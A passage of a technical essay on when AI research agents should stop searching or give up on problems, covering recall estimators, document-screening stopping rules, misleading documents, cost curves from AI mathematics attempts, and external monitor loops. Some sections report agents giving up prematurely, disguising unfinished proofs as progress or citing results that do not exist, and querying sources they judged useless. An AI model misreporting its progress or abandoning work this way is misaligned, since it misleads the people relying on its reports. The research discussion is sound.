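| Tongyi-DR | 37.9% | 47.9% | 77.8 | 33.6 |
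| WebWeaver | 47.8% | 51.3% | 75.0 | 50.7 |

With the controller, the agents made on average 14 fewer searches and gained about 3 points of accuracy. Some of that gain may come from better queries, because the controller ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is stronger than the small models most of the agents used. ReAct and WebWeaver already ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their gains of about 3.5 points are a fairer measure of the controller's effect.

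The results on the other two sets were more mixed. On the translated documents, the controller halved CPM-Explore's searches, and the agent's recall, the share of relevant documents it found, fell from 52.1% to 42.5%, although Soudani and colleagues write that performance improved or held steady for every agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, the controller ordered a stop in about 62% of runs. In 35% of those, the agent found more relevant documents than it had without the controller, and in 18% it found fewer. An 18% loss rate is too high to support the researchers' conclusion that the stops did not cut off productive searches, although chance may explain some of the losses.

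Low novelty should lead to a new query before it leads to a stop, as one of the successes shows. The task was to name an actress whom the authorities had prosecuted over a play in the early 1970s. Working alone, the agent ran 89 rounds of generic queries about actresses and prosecutions and found nothing relevant. The controller detected the repetition and inferred that the country was probably under political repression. It tried Turkey, without success, and then Greece under the military junta, which brought up five relevant documents at once. Similarly, a search for "reward-seeking" could miss an experiment on varied training that describes models "gaming their tests" and never uses the term.

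The controller could also stop a search too early or let it run too long. In one run, the agent had found the film it was looking for and made a last check, which returned nothing new. The controller stopped the search before the agent had settled on the title, and the final answer left it out. In another, the agent had the right answer but kept looking for a director's university, which no document in the collection mentioned. The run took 63 rounds, compared with 32 without the controller.

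Open research questions will often have missing information of this kind, since some criteria may have no evidence anywhere. Coverage also worked well only when the question came with its own criteria. On the other two sets, a model had to write the criteria, and recall was usually better without coverage. The five agents would also have to write their own criteria, and could easily omit the most important one.

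### Estimating what nobody has found

Novelty describes the searches an agent has already made. Statisticians can also estimate what is still missing, and their methods work for arguments as well as documents. Suppose the agents list objections to the claim that varied training increases reward-seeking. They mention objections 100 times in total and raise 40 distinct ones, 12 of them once and 6 twice.

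The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next mention will be a new objection by dividing the number of objections raised exactly once by the total number of mentions. Here, 12 objections were raised exactly once in 100 mentions, so the estimate is 12%. The method works because if we remove one of the 100 mentions at random, there is a 12% chance that its objection appears nowhere among the other 99, so it would have been new to anyone who had heard only those.

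Chao's estimator gives the number of objections that nobody has raised. If f₁ is the number raised once and f₂ the number raised twice, the estimate is

f₁² / (2f₂) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12

so there are probably at least 52 objections in all. The formula follows from a simple model in which every objection comes up λ times on average, at random. The shares of objections that come up zero times, once and twice are then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second share and dividing by twice the third gives the first. If some objections come up more readily than others, the result tends to be too small, which is why Chao's estimate counts as a lower bound.

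The uncertainty is large, with the usual 95% interval for this example running from 3 to 45 unseen objections. If there are 12 and all are equally likely to come up, another 100 mentions would reveal about 8 of them. The estimates also don't measure importance, and an objection that only one agent thought of may change the developer's decision.

In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to documents. They had five programs search the same collection separately, four with different ranking methods and one at random, and counted how many programs had found each relevant document. In one case, after the reviewer had made 500 decisions, the programs had found 92 relevant documents. Of these, 40 were found by only one program and 33 by exactly two. The formula gave an estimated total of 116,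 with an interval from 103 to 145. The true number was 120.

### Why copies of one model make the estimates too low

Chao's formula covers only objections that the agents have some chance of raising. If all five agents run on a model that never generates objections to how researchers measured reward-seeking in o3, another thousand mentions won't include one. As the agents repeat the same objections, fewer remain that only one agent has raised, so both estimates fall towards zero even though that objection is still missing.

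Discussion makes this worse. Suppose the agents read each other's lists and then repeat six of the objections raised only once. There are now 106 mentions, with 6 objections raised once and 12 raised twice. The Good–Turing estimate falls to 6/106, or about 6%, and Chao's estimate falls from 12 unseen objections to 1.5, although no agent has raised a new objection. The harness should therefore collect each agent's list before the agents see each other's. It also needs a consistent rule for merging similar objections, because counting two wordings of the same point separately inflates the estimates.

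Using different models helps only if they don't share some other blind spot. The seven agents that Soudani and colleagues tested ran on several models but all used the same search tool on each set of questions, which may be why they all missed some of the same documents. A harness could give one agent a different search engine and have another follow citations from known papers. It could also include a random searcher, as Bron and colleagues did, to look where the others have no reason to.

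### What document screening has learned

Lawyers and medical researchers have faced this stopping problem for years. A lawsuit may require a company to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions, and a medical review aims to find every study of a treatment. In technology-assisted review, reviewers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, a program ranks the rest, and the reviewers continue from the top. They need to know when they have found enough, usually measured by recall, the share of all relevant documents that they have found.

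A popular rule is to stop after a long run of irrelevant documents, such as 50 or 200. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) explains the economic logic. If one document in a hundred is relevant, reviewers have to read about a hundred to find the next one, and at some point that is not worth the effort. But such a run is weak evidence of high recall. When 1% of the remaining documents are relevant, the next 50 will all be irrelevant about 60% of the time. If 10,000 documents remain, reviewers who stop then would miss about 100 relevant ones. Bron and colleagues report that such rules often give low recall or save little work.

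Random samples can provide a guarantee about recall, but they require labeling many documents. Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents, according to Yang and colleagues. If 1% of the collection is relevant, someone has to label about 38,500 random documents to find that many.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, found that all but one of the rules that claimed to certify recall failed to do so. The usual fault was repeated testing, as with repeated looks at a clinical trial. A common rule estimates recall after every batch and stops the first time the estimate reaches the goal, which is more likely to happen when the estimate is too high. In a simple case they analyse, a goal of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents would give an average recall of only about 45%.

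Another common practice is to wait until the review seems finished, sample the unread documents, and stop if none in the sample is relevant. Otherwise, the reviewers continue and test again later. If 2% of the unread documents are relevant, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no relevant documents. If that percentage stays about the same between tests, the reviewers have a 51% chance of stopping by the fifth test.

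Lewis and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the stopping point in advance. Before the review starts, separate staff draw a random sample and set aside the relevant documents in it. If there are 14, the review must continue until it has found all of them to certify 80% recall with 95% confidence. If it had found less than 80% of all relevant documents, the chance that it had found all 14 would be under 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 50 relevant documents in the sample, the review must find 45, and with 158 it must find 135.

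Using the smallest sample, 14 documents, usually increases the total reading, because the last of them may be near the bottom of the ranking. For one topic, the worst case with 14 sampled documents required 14 times as much reading as the worst case with 30, even counting the extra sampling needed to find 30.

Chao-based rules need no large random sample, but they do need several separate searches. Across 94 collections, the five programs run by Bron and colleagues had to read 33% of the documents on average to reach 95% recall, compared with 22% for the best single method. Both figures assume that the review stops exactly when it reaches 95% recall, so the extra reading is needed to estimate what is missing. The estimates also fluctuate early on, and a cautious reviewer should use the upper end of the interval. In the case with 92 documents found, this would give an estimated recall of 63%,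 when the true recall was 77%.

The certificate is the hardest of these to use on the open web, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything relevant to reward-seeking. It could work for a bounded collection, such as the developer's archive of training reports. A rough substitute is to ask an expert for a list of relevant papers, hide it from the agents, and count how many they find. Experts tend to list well-known papers, though, so finding all of them would not show that the agents had found 80% of the obscure ones.

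### Whether another document would change the decision

High recall may be more than the developer needs. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, propose to continue only while another document might be worth more to the decision than it costs to read. A patent examiner, for example, needs only one earlier document that describes the invention to reject an application, and finding twenty more would change nothing. Their rule is to read the next document if

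chance that it is decisive × value of knowing the answer for certain > cost of reading it

Failed searches count as evidence too. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a relevant document exists. If one does, each of the top ten search results has a 10% chance of being relevant. If all ten turn out to be irrelevant, the agent's belief that a relevant document exists should drop to 26%. With a poor search engine that gives each result a 1% chance, it should drop only to 47%. So agents need to know how good their search is before they treat a failed search as a sign that there is nothing to find.

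In one test on patents, the simplest version of the rule stopped after 3.4 documents on average and led to the right decision 89% of the time. A version of the recall certificate stopped after 2,148 and always led to the right decision. Under the assumed payoffs, the short review did much better because the penalty for reading 2,148 documents exceeded the value of any decision. That penalty would have to be about a hundred times smaller, relative to the stakes, for the long review to do as well.

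The results on medical reviews were closer. Each study shifts an estimate only a little, so a single document may seem worthless even when a group of them could change the decision. The rule usually did better when it valued documents in batches than when it valued only the next one, as with the replications that had to come in threes. In one of the three settings, a fixed reading budget did best.

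The formula can also stop too early for a different reason. There is an even chance that varied training causes reward-seeking, and the developer currently plans to build the $40,000 tests. Knowing the answer would be worth $20,000, because half the time it would save the cost of the tests. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the next document proves that there is no effect. Under the rule, that chance is worth 1% of $20,000, or $200. But such a proof would save the full $40,000, so a 1% chance of finding it is worth $400. Fletcher and Stevenson treat their product as an upper limit, but it is too low here because it includes the chance that the answer is "no" twice. If each document cost $300, the rule would end a search that was still worth continuing.

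The rule gets its probabilities from past searches with labelled documents. The agents have no such searches for reward-seeking, so they would have to estimate the probabilities from similar questions. The patent version also treats a relevant document as proof and stops as soon as it finds one, which is dangerous when the document is false.

### A search that ends on a false document

*DRNoise* (2026) measures the effect of one misleading document on AI agents. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The document collection contains two separate sets of records, either of which is enough to work out the answer, but no document states it directly. The experimenters tested agents on each task with the original documents, and again after adding a short, ordinary-looking document that directly stated a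 wrong answer. For the supplier task, they added a review in a trade publication.

GPT-5.4's average accuracy over three runs fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 88.7% to 1.0%. All four models that did well without the false document lost between 66 and 88 percentage points.

GPT-5.4 also searched less with the false document present, averaging 4.5 searches per task compared with 7.1 without it. It retrieved a complete set of records on only 16 tasks, down from 45. In every run with the false document, it also retrieved at least one of the true records, which gave it a reason to look further, but it usually stopped without a complete set.

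The paper includes a simple model of how stopping too soon can leave a false claim standing. If an agent needs m more searches to refute a false claim, and stops with probability s before each one, it accepts the claim with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each search and needs three more searches to reach the right answer, it ends up with the false answer 49% of the time. Raising the cap on searches would not help, because the agent stops long before it reaches the cap.

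Stopping early doesn't explain every false answer. In two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent had already received evidence that refuted the claim and gave the false answer anyway. Still, when they gave GPT-5.4 all the records at once, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly despite the false document. This suggests that the model can usually resolve the conflict once it has the evidence, and that getting it to collect the evidence is harder.

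Giving GPT-5.4 a general instruction to verify what it found raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100 in the run used for these tests. More specific instructions to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 67 and 64. But the researchers wrote those instructions knowing what the trap was, so the scores are better evidence of what is possible than of what a designer should expect. The tasks were also unusually hard, because the direct answer was always false and finding the true one always took work. On the open web, a page that answers a question directly is often right.

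The earlier stopping rules offer little protection against false documents. A false document can appear to satisfy every criterion, which raises coverage, and agents that all find the same one will seem to have little left to discover. Under the decision-theoretic rule, the next document seems almost worthless once agents are nearly certain.

When a search turns up a direct answer, a harness can keep the search open until an agent has traced the answer to the underlying data and looked for evidence against it. If a blog post says that varied training doubles reward-seeking, the agents should find the experiment behind the figure and check whether it held the length of training constant. If they can't find the experiment, they should tell the developer that the figure rests on a single post.

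## When to give up on an unsolved problem

Agents can't check an answer about reward-seeking, so a false document can end their search. For other problems, a program can verify a formal proof, run an attack on a cipher or test a counterexample. Agents working on such a problem will know if they solve it, but they can't tell beforehand whether they will, so they need a rule for how much failure to accept before giving up.

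### How failure lowers the belief

Let p be the probability, before work begins, that this particular system can solve the problem. It covers the chance that no solution exists as well as the chance that the system could never find it. Suppose that a system able to solve the problem succeeds at a constant rate r per hour. The chance that it has still failed after t hours is e^(−rt), while a system that cannot solve the problem is certain to fail. By Bayes' rule, the belief that success is possible after t hours of failure is

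q = p e^(−rt) / (p e^(−rt) + 1 − p)

If a solution is worth V, the next hour is worth about q × r × V. The agents should stop when this falls to the cost of an hour, c:

q r V = c

The rule looks only one step ahead, which was a mistake in the replication case but is right here. Each failure makes the next hour less promising, so an hour that isn't worth buying now won't become worth buying later. Solving for the stopping time gives

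T = (1/r) × ln[ p/(1 − p) × (rV − c)/c ]

If T is negative, the work isn't worth starting.

### What the rule would have said about HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme proposed as a US standard for resisting quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when a team of agents running on Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a symmetry in its mathematics that halves its effective key length. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

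Suppose, using invented values, that the attack was worth $1 million and a capable system had a 5% chance of finding it in each hour. The agents should then stop when their belief falls to 1 in 30, which takes about 50 hours from a prior of 0.3 and about 67 hours from a prior of 0.5. A designer with the lower prior would have stopped the 60-hour project before it finished, but one with the higher prior would not have. The table shows the stopping time in hours for other values.

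| Prior | r = 0.05 | r = 0.02 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Do not start | Do not start | Do not start |
| 0.1 | 23 | 10 | Do not start |
| 0.3 | 50 | 78 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 120 | 161 |

If agents are slower to solve problems that can be solved, it can make sense for them to keep trying longer, because each hour of failure is weaker evidence that the problem can't be solved. The slower rate can also make the problem not worth attempting.

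Although the budgets in the table range from nothing to about $268,000, a moderate error in the prior does little harm. If the true prior is 30% and the designer uses 50%, the expected gain from the project falls only from about $208,000 to $201,000, because each of the 17 extra hours is worth nearly what it costs. Starting work on problems that are almost all out of reach is much more harmful. If the true prior is 3% and the designer uses 50%, the expected loss is about $81,000 per problem. It is therefore much more important to find out whether the prior is nearer 3% or 30% than whether it is 30% or 50%.

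### Why published successes give a bad prior

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten solutions to problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. The announcement would look the same whether the ten solutions came from twelve attempts, which would suggest a prior probability of success above 0.8, or from a thousand, which would suggest about 0.01.

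OpenAI disclosed how many problems its model had attempted for a larger release in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, whereas an earlier announcement had implied a rate of 45%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted.

Other reports cover whole lists of problems, including the failures. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 attempt at the 700 questions then listed as open on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) covers attempts at 353 Erdős statements and 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an encyclopedia of integer sequences. It used Lean, a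 language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 Erdős conjectures that Bloom had chosen for their difficulty and interest.

| Test | Problems | Limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 Erdős problems | One pass, then human grading | 5 apparently new solutions (0.7%) |
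| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Erdős statements | 3,000 episodes of work | 9 (2.5%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 492 OEIS conjectures | Not given | 44 (9%) |
| Adamczewski, best model | The same 492 | $50 | 147 (30%) |
| Adamczewski, best model | 100 of the 492, chosen at random | $200 | 44 (44%) |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, best model | 68 hard Erdős conjectures | $300 | 2 (3%) |

The rates range from under 1% to 44%, so a designer has to find the list that most resembles the new problem. Most of the OEIS conjectures had probably received little attention, while mathematicians had worked on most of the 68 Erdős conjectures for decades. Some questions listed as "open" may also have been solved already. Feng and colleagues report 13 successes among their 700 "open" questions, but 8 of those 13 already had solutions in the literature, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating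 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs.

Knowing that a solution exists isn't enough to decide whether to give up on a problem. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved but not published. On one of them, no system made substantial progress.

Published costs are misleading in the same way as published successes. After their main test, Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with the best model, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which brought the number of solved conjectures to five. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, but including the failed attempts, the total was more than $220,000, or $44,000 per solved conjecture.

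The average computing time in OpenAI's October release could similarly mislead someone deciding when to give up. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. If failed attempts took as long on average, the company used about 32 hours per result, including the failures. The average is also a poor guide to how much computing to allow for a particular problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, used millions of dollars of computing.

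### Reading the rule from a curve

With a good list of similar problems, a designer doesn't need separate guesses for p and r. Let S(x) be the share of the list that agents solve by the time they have spent x dollars on each problem. For a problem that is still unsolved at that point, the chance that the next dollar solves it is

S′(x) / (1 − S(x))

and the agents should continue while this chance times V exceeds one dollar.

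Adamczewski found that the share of OEIS conjectures solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. At $50, with 30% solved, spending another dollar on an unsolved conjecture is worthwhile if a solution is worth more than about $800. At $200, with 44% solved, a solution has to be worth more than about $2,600. These figures are rough because the two percentages come from different models and the agents knew their budgets, which may have affected how they worked.

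The chance of success falls more slowly on this curve than in the single-rate formula. A list contains both easy and hard problems, and those left after the easy ones are solved may need more time. A designer who fits one rate to the quick successes will tend to give up too soon.

### Which hours count as failures

The formula also assumes that success could come in any hour. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran repeated attempts, the model solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, taking 11.5 hours on average. At a constant success rate, about a third of those attempts would have finished within five hours, but none took less than about five. Finding an argument and writing it in Lean evidently takes a minimum amount of time, so a lack of success in the early hours is weak evidence that an attempt will fail.

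Some failures give no evidence about whether a problem can be solved. In tests of a proof-writing system called *h1* (2026), all 16 attempts at one Erdős problem ended because the proof-checking software timed out, though the agent built by Tsoukalas and colleagues had already solved that problem. A harness should record why each attempt ended and lower the estimated probability of a solution only after failures in which the agents had a real chance.

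Agents can also fail because they hardly try. Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best attack against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. The first runs ended with messages to the effect that there was "nothing easy to find". A researcher told the model to look for new ideas and later rejected its proposal to switch to another cipher. Within days it found an idea that made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. So an agent's claim that a problem is impossible is weak evidence, particularly if the agent has run few experiments. But this example is a published success, and the same encouragement on a hopeless problem would only have cost more money.

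Checking results also costs money. HAWK's attackers could test their attack by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES result. Of the 200 candidate solutions from Feng and colleagues that experts could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Formal proof would catch the flawed arguments, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

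If false candidates appear at a rate of f per hour and each costs k to reject, the agents should stop when q r V = c + f k. In the HAWK example, if one false candidate appeared every ten hours and rejecting it took $20,000 of an expert's time, the stopping time for a prior of 0.3 would fall from 50 hours to 34.

### Partial progress

Failure lowers the agents' belief that their attempt can succeed, but a promising intermediate result can raise it. After 40 hours without success, a prior of 30% has fallen to 5.5%. Suppose the agents then prove a lemma of a kind that is twice as common in attempts that can succeed as in those that cannot. The odds double, the belief rises to about 10%, and the agents should work about 14 hours longer than they otherwise would have. If such lemmas are equally common in both kinds of attempt, the agents should not extend the work.

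Apparent progress on an unsolved problem is often worthless. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated unfinished proofs from a sample of problems their agent failed to solve. The agent had frequently moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, which was the target slightly reworded. Telling it not to do this didn't help. Other unfinished proofs relied on supposedly established results that didn't exist. A count such as "four of five steps proved" can therefore look encouraging when the agent has done only the routine work. Before extending the budget, a harness should have another agent check whether the remaining step is any easier than the original problem.

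An intermediate result may also be valuable in itself. About 27% of the results in OpenAI's October release settled special cases. If agents can expect to find such a result, its value belongs in the calculation alongside V.

### Several lines of attack

Agents often have more than one idea to try, so they can give up on one without giving up on the problem. Suppose one approach has a 30% chance of being workable and, if it is, succeeds at a rate of 0.05 per hour. Another has a 10% chance of being workable and a rate of 0.1 per hour. The chances of success in the next hour are about 1.5% and 1%, so the agents should start with the first approach. After about 11 hours of failure, its chance of success in the next hour also falls to 1%, and the agents should then divide their time between the two. They should abandon the problem only when even the best remaining approach isn't worth another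 hour.

This calculation treats the approaches as independent. If HAWK had been secure, every attack would have failed, so failure with one approach should also have lowered the agents' belief in the others. Repeated failure to prove a conjecture, however, makes it somewhat more likely to be false, which is a reason to try a different approach and look for a counterexample. Two of the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved turned out to be false.

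One agent's verdict is not enough reason to drop an idea. In the HAWK project, two agents investigated the idea that eventually worked, and one of them rejected it as infeasible. If an agent wrongly rejects a good idea 40% of the time, two agents working independently will both do so 16% of the time. Restarting a failed attempt can help for the same reason. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős conjectures in only one of three attempts. At that success rate, the model would fail all three attempts at a problem it can solve about 30% of the time.

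*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), by an outside cryptographer, observes that the HAWK attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. A designer might reasonably set a higher prior on success when the agents can list known methods that nobody has yet applied to the problem. Once all of these methods have failed, the case for continuing is much weaker.

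### When a stronger model is on its way

It can be worth returning to an abandoned problem when a newer model is available. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent solved 44 of the 492 OEIS conjectures using a model released in February 2026. In Adamczewski's test, a model released in May solved 147, at a similar cost of about $10 per solved conjecture. These included at least 103 of the 448 conjectures that the earlier agent had failed to solve, or 23%. The two systems also differed in design, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement. Only the newest of the five models solved any of the 68 harder conjectures.

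If a stronger model is due soon, the benefit of solving a problem today is only that of having the solution now rather than later. Suppose a model due in three months will solve anything that today's model can, at a cost of $20,000, and that the delay would reduce the solution's value by $100,000. Solving the problem today then gains the sum of these, $120,000, instead of $1 million. With the other HAWK figures and a prior of 0.3, the agents should stop after about 2 hours instead of 50. If the delay would reduce the value by $500,000, they should stop after about 37 hours.

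Delay does more harm on some problems than on others. Finding a flaw in a proposed standard is most useful before anyone adopts it, while a conjecture about integer sequences can usually wait. Delay also gives competitors time to solve the problem first. Feng and colleagues published their paper less than two months after their first evaluations, and in that time other people independently reached 5 of their 13 results.

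### Leaving the cost to others

Waiting is also attractive when somebody else might do the work. Suppose five teams can see each other's results, and each would gain $200,000 if any of them solved the problem. Their combined gain would be $1 million, so with a prior of 0.3 they should work for up to 50 hours in total. But a team that pays for its own hours and counts only its own gain will stop when the belief falls to 1 in 6. The teams reach that point after 15 hours of work in total, when the chance that any of them has found a solution is 16%, compared with 28% after 50 hours. Each team would also prefer the others to pay for those 15 hours.

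Economists call this strategic experimentation. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses players who repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one that may pay off after a random time. When the players base their choices on their shared belief about the risky option, they always experiment too little because they free-ride on each other. They also can't all follow a simple rule such as "work until the belief falls to 1 in 6" in equilibrium, because a player who expects the others to keep working has a reason to stop earlier. In this model, the outcome improves when the players share the work more equally. If they keep taking turns, they can gather nearly the right amount of information, though still too slowly.

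Partial success can make players more willing to continue. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) describes an encouragement effect, in which one player works for longer than it would alone because its results may bring the others back. For example, a team that proves a useful lemma might draw in other teams. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, study two players whose technologies give them different abilities. They find that every equilibrium of the type they consider involves the same amount of experimentation, but some equilibria take longer to settle the question.

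Five agents in one harness have no reason to free-ride if they share a goal and a budget. A designer could give them a reason by setting a separate token allowance for each agent, or by scoring each one on its results minus its spending. The theory doesn't show that language models would respond to those incentives as its players do, but the designer can avoid the risk by calculating the stopping point from the whole group's spending and gains and assigning each agent's hours directly.

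Separate laboratories don't share a budget and often can't see one another's failures. If five of them each valued a solution at $1 million and initially put the chance that the problem was solvable at 3 in 10, each could spend $84,000 on the same hopeless problem. If the first laboratory published its failure, the others would start at 1 in 30, and another hour of work would no longer be worth its cost.

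## Who should have the power to stop

The power to stop a deliberation can belong to the working agents, a separate judge model, the harness or a person. Each has different information and may stop too soon or too late for different reasons.

| Who decides | Information available | Why it may stop too soon | Why it may go on too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working agents | Everything they have read and tried | A finished-looking report completes their task | Another search is always possible, and somebody else pays for it |
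| Judge model | Only what the harness or the agents pass on | A well-written report can hide a gap | It can ask for more evidence without doing the work |
| Harness | Counts, costs and recorded verdicts | The cap may be too low for a hard question | The condition for stopping may be impossible to meet |
| Human | The stakes, and usually a summary of the work | Approving takes less time than checking | Nobody may be available to approve the stop |

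The people who build or run a system have a stake in when its agents stop, too. A company that charges by the token earns more if the agents continue, while a developer with a training run on hold saves time if they stop.

### Agents that ignore their own judgments

The working agents know most about the search, so letting them end it would be convenient. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act on what they know about a failing source. Seven agents answered questions that required combining two facts. They had a tool for searching ten paragraphs and could take at most eight actions. The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. In some runs the tool failed throughout. In others it recovered after one to three results, or worked at first and failed later.

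To record judgments separately from actions, the researchers copied the conversation after each result and asked the model, in the copy only, whether that result was useful. Wherever they recorded these judgments, the agents called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after calling five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents chose to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When the harness made it answer, it was right on 114.

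The original instructions did not mention the limit on actions or that a missing answer counted as wrong, so continuing may have seemed reasonable. The researchers therefore tried giving the agents more information. They also needed a way to tell whether any change in stopping was a response to the evidence.

### Stopping on evidence or on time

An agent that stops late in a failing search may be responding to the failures or only to the passing of time. Comparing stops after four or five failures with stops after one or two doesn't show which. A simulated agent that ignored the evidence and always answered at its sixth action still scored +0.5 on that comparison.

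Zhang and colleagues therefore compare runs at the same step. After five results, for example, an agent has judged all five useless in some runs. In others, it found one useful result earlier but judged the latest ones useless. If it answers next in 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, the contrast is +0.30. An agent that stops at a fixed step or waits for the deadline behaves the same in both groups, so its contrast is zero. The table combines decisions after three to six results and leaves out the last action, when an agent must answer or fail.

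| Model | No help | Budget stated | Rule in the prompt | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

A negative contrast is not necessarily a fault, since an agent that has found something useful has more reason to answer. In a separate analysis that accounted for this, each further useless judgment lowered the three smaller models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points when they had no help, and raised it by 15 to 17 points under the enforced rule.

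### Rules in the prompt and rules in the harness

When the prompt stated the budget and counted down the remaining actions, the three smaller models answered more often, but 51% to 79% of their answers on a failing source came at the last possible action. When the researchers doubled the budget, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the agents made about twice as many tool calls without getting more answers right. Success rates alone would not have shown this, because with eight actions the stated budget did about as well as the enforced rule for two of these models and better for the third.

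Another prompt told the agents to stop searching after five useless results in a row and answer from their own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed this rule. The other two models in the table answered early, regardless of how they had judged the results. Showing the smaller models a running count of the results they had judged useless did not make them stop based on the count either.

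In the enforced version, the harness kept the count and, after five useless judgments in a row, removed every action except answering. Average success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four models in the table and Claude Haiku 4.5. Doubling the budget did not change the stopping point. For three of the four models in the table, the harness could extract the judgments from the agent's ordinary written reasoning, which avoided the extra calls.

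Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Without help, it was more likely to answer after a longer run of failures, with a contrast of +0.12 on a version of the measure based on when the source failed. But it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Enforcement raised its success on a failing source from 40% to 51%. Newer models may need less enforcement, and a designer can check by running the same comparison.

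A threshold of five does not suit every source. The researchers chose it for sources that recovered after at most three failures. When the source recovered only after five, the enforced rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14. Forcing an answer from memory makes sense only if the agent might know the answer. For the reward-seeking question, the harness should instead close the failing source and require a new direction or a deferral.

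### Stopping at the first defensible result

Agents can also give up on a search too easily. When a source was failing, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions from memory with its reasoning mode on and 11% with it off. When the source recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) gave a research agent running on GPT-5.5 a longer project: improving the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. A prompt that encouraged it to borrow mechanisms from other fields changed where it started, but it still stopped after one pass.

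The researchers then ran the agent in an external loop, in which a monitor program started the agent, waited for complete result files and sent a summary to a judge model. The judge gave advice, but only the monitor could record the run as finished. The loop can reopen a project after the agent has written its final report, when a prompt can no longer affect anything.

In one run, the loop blocked a stop and made the agent try combinations of mechanisms it had skipped, but the agent still kept the original model. In another, the loop blocked a stop because the proposed improvement was within the noise of the evaluation. It also rejected the highest-scoring candidate in one run. That candidate scored 0.6774 overall, against 0.6767 for a gentler version, but it reduced the score for northern forests by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the gentler version.

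The clearest evidence comes from a single run, and the study doesn't measure how often a refusal improves the result. It helped that the judge examined the regional results and had not produced the candidate. But the judge used the same model as the agent, so it could still share the agent's misconceptions about fires.

### Setting the conditions before the search

A designer can make early stops less likely by defining "enough evidence" before an agent finds any. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prepares sales reports about companies. Before each step, the agent lists what it must establish. For a company's organisational structure, the list might include the relevant teams, the people in key roles and who makes decisions. The agent then searches until it judges that it has established everything on the list.

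Without the conditions, the share of checklist questions with a detailed, usable answer fell from 82% to 74%, and calls to public search tools fell from 327 to 224. The test covered only ten companies, and its checklist favoured reports that covered more topics. But the results suggest that, without the conditions, the agents stopped while useful information was still available.

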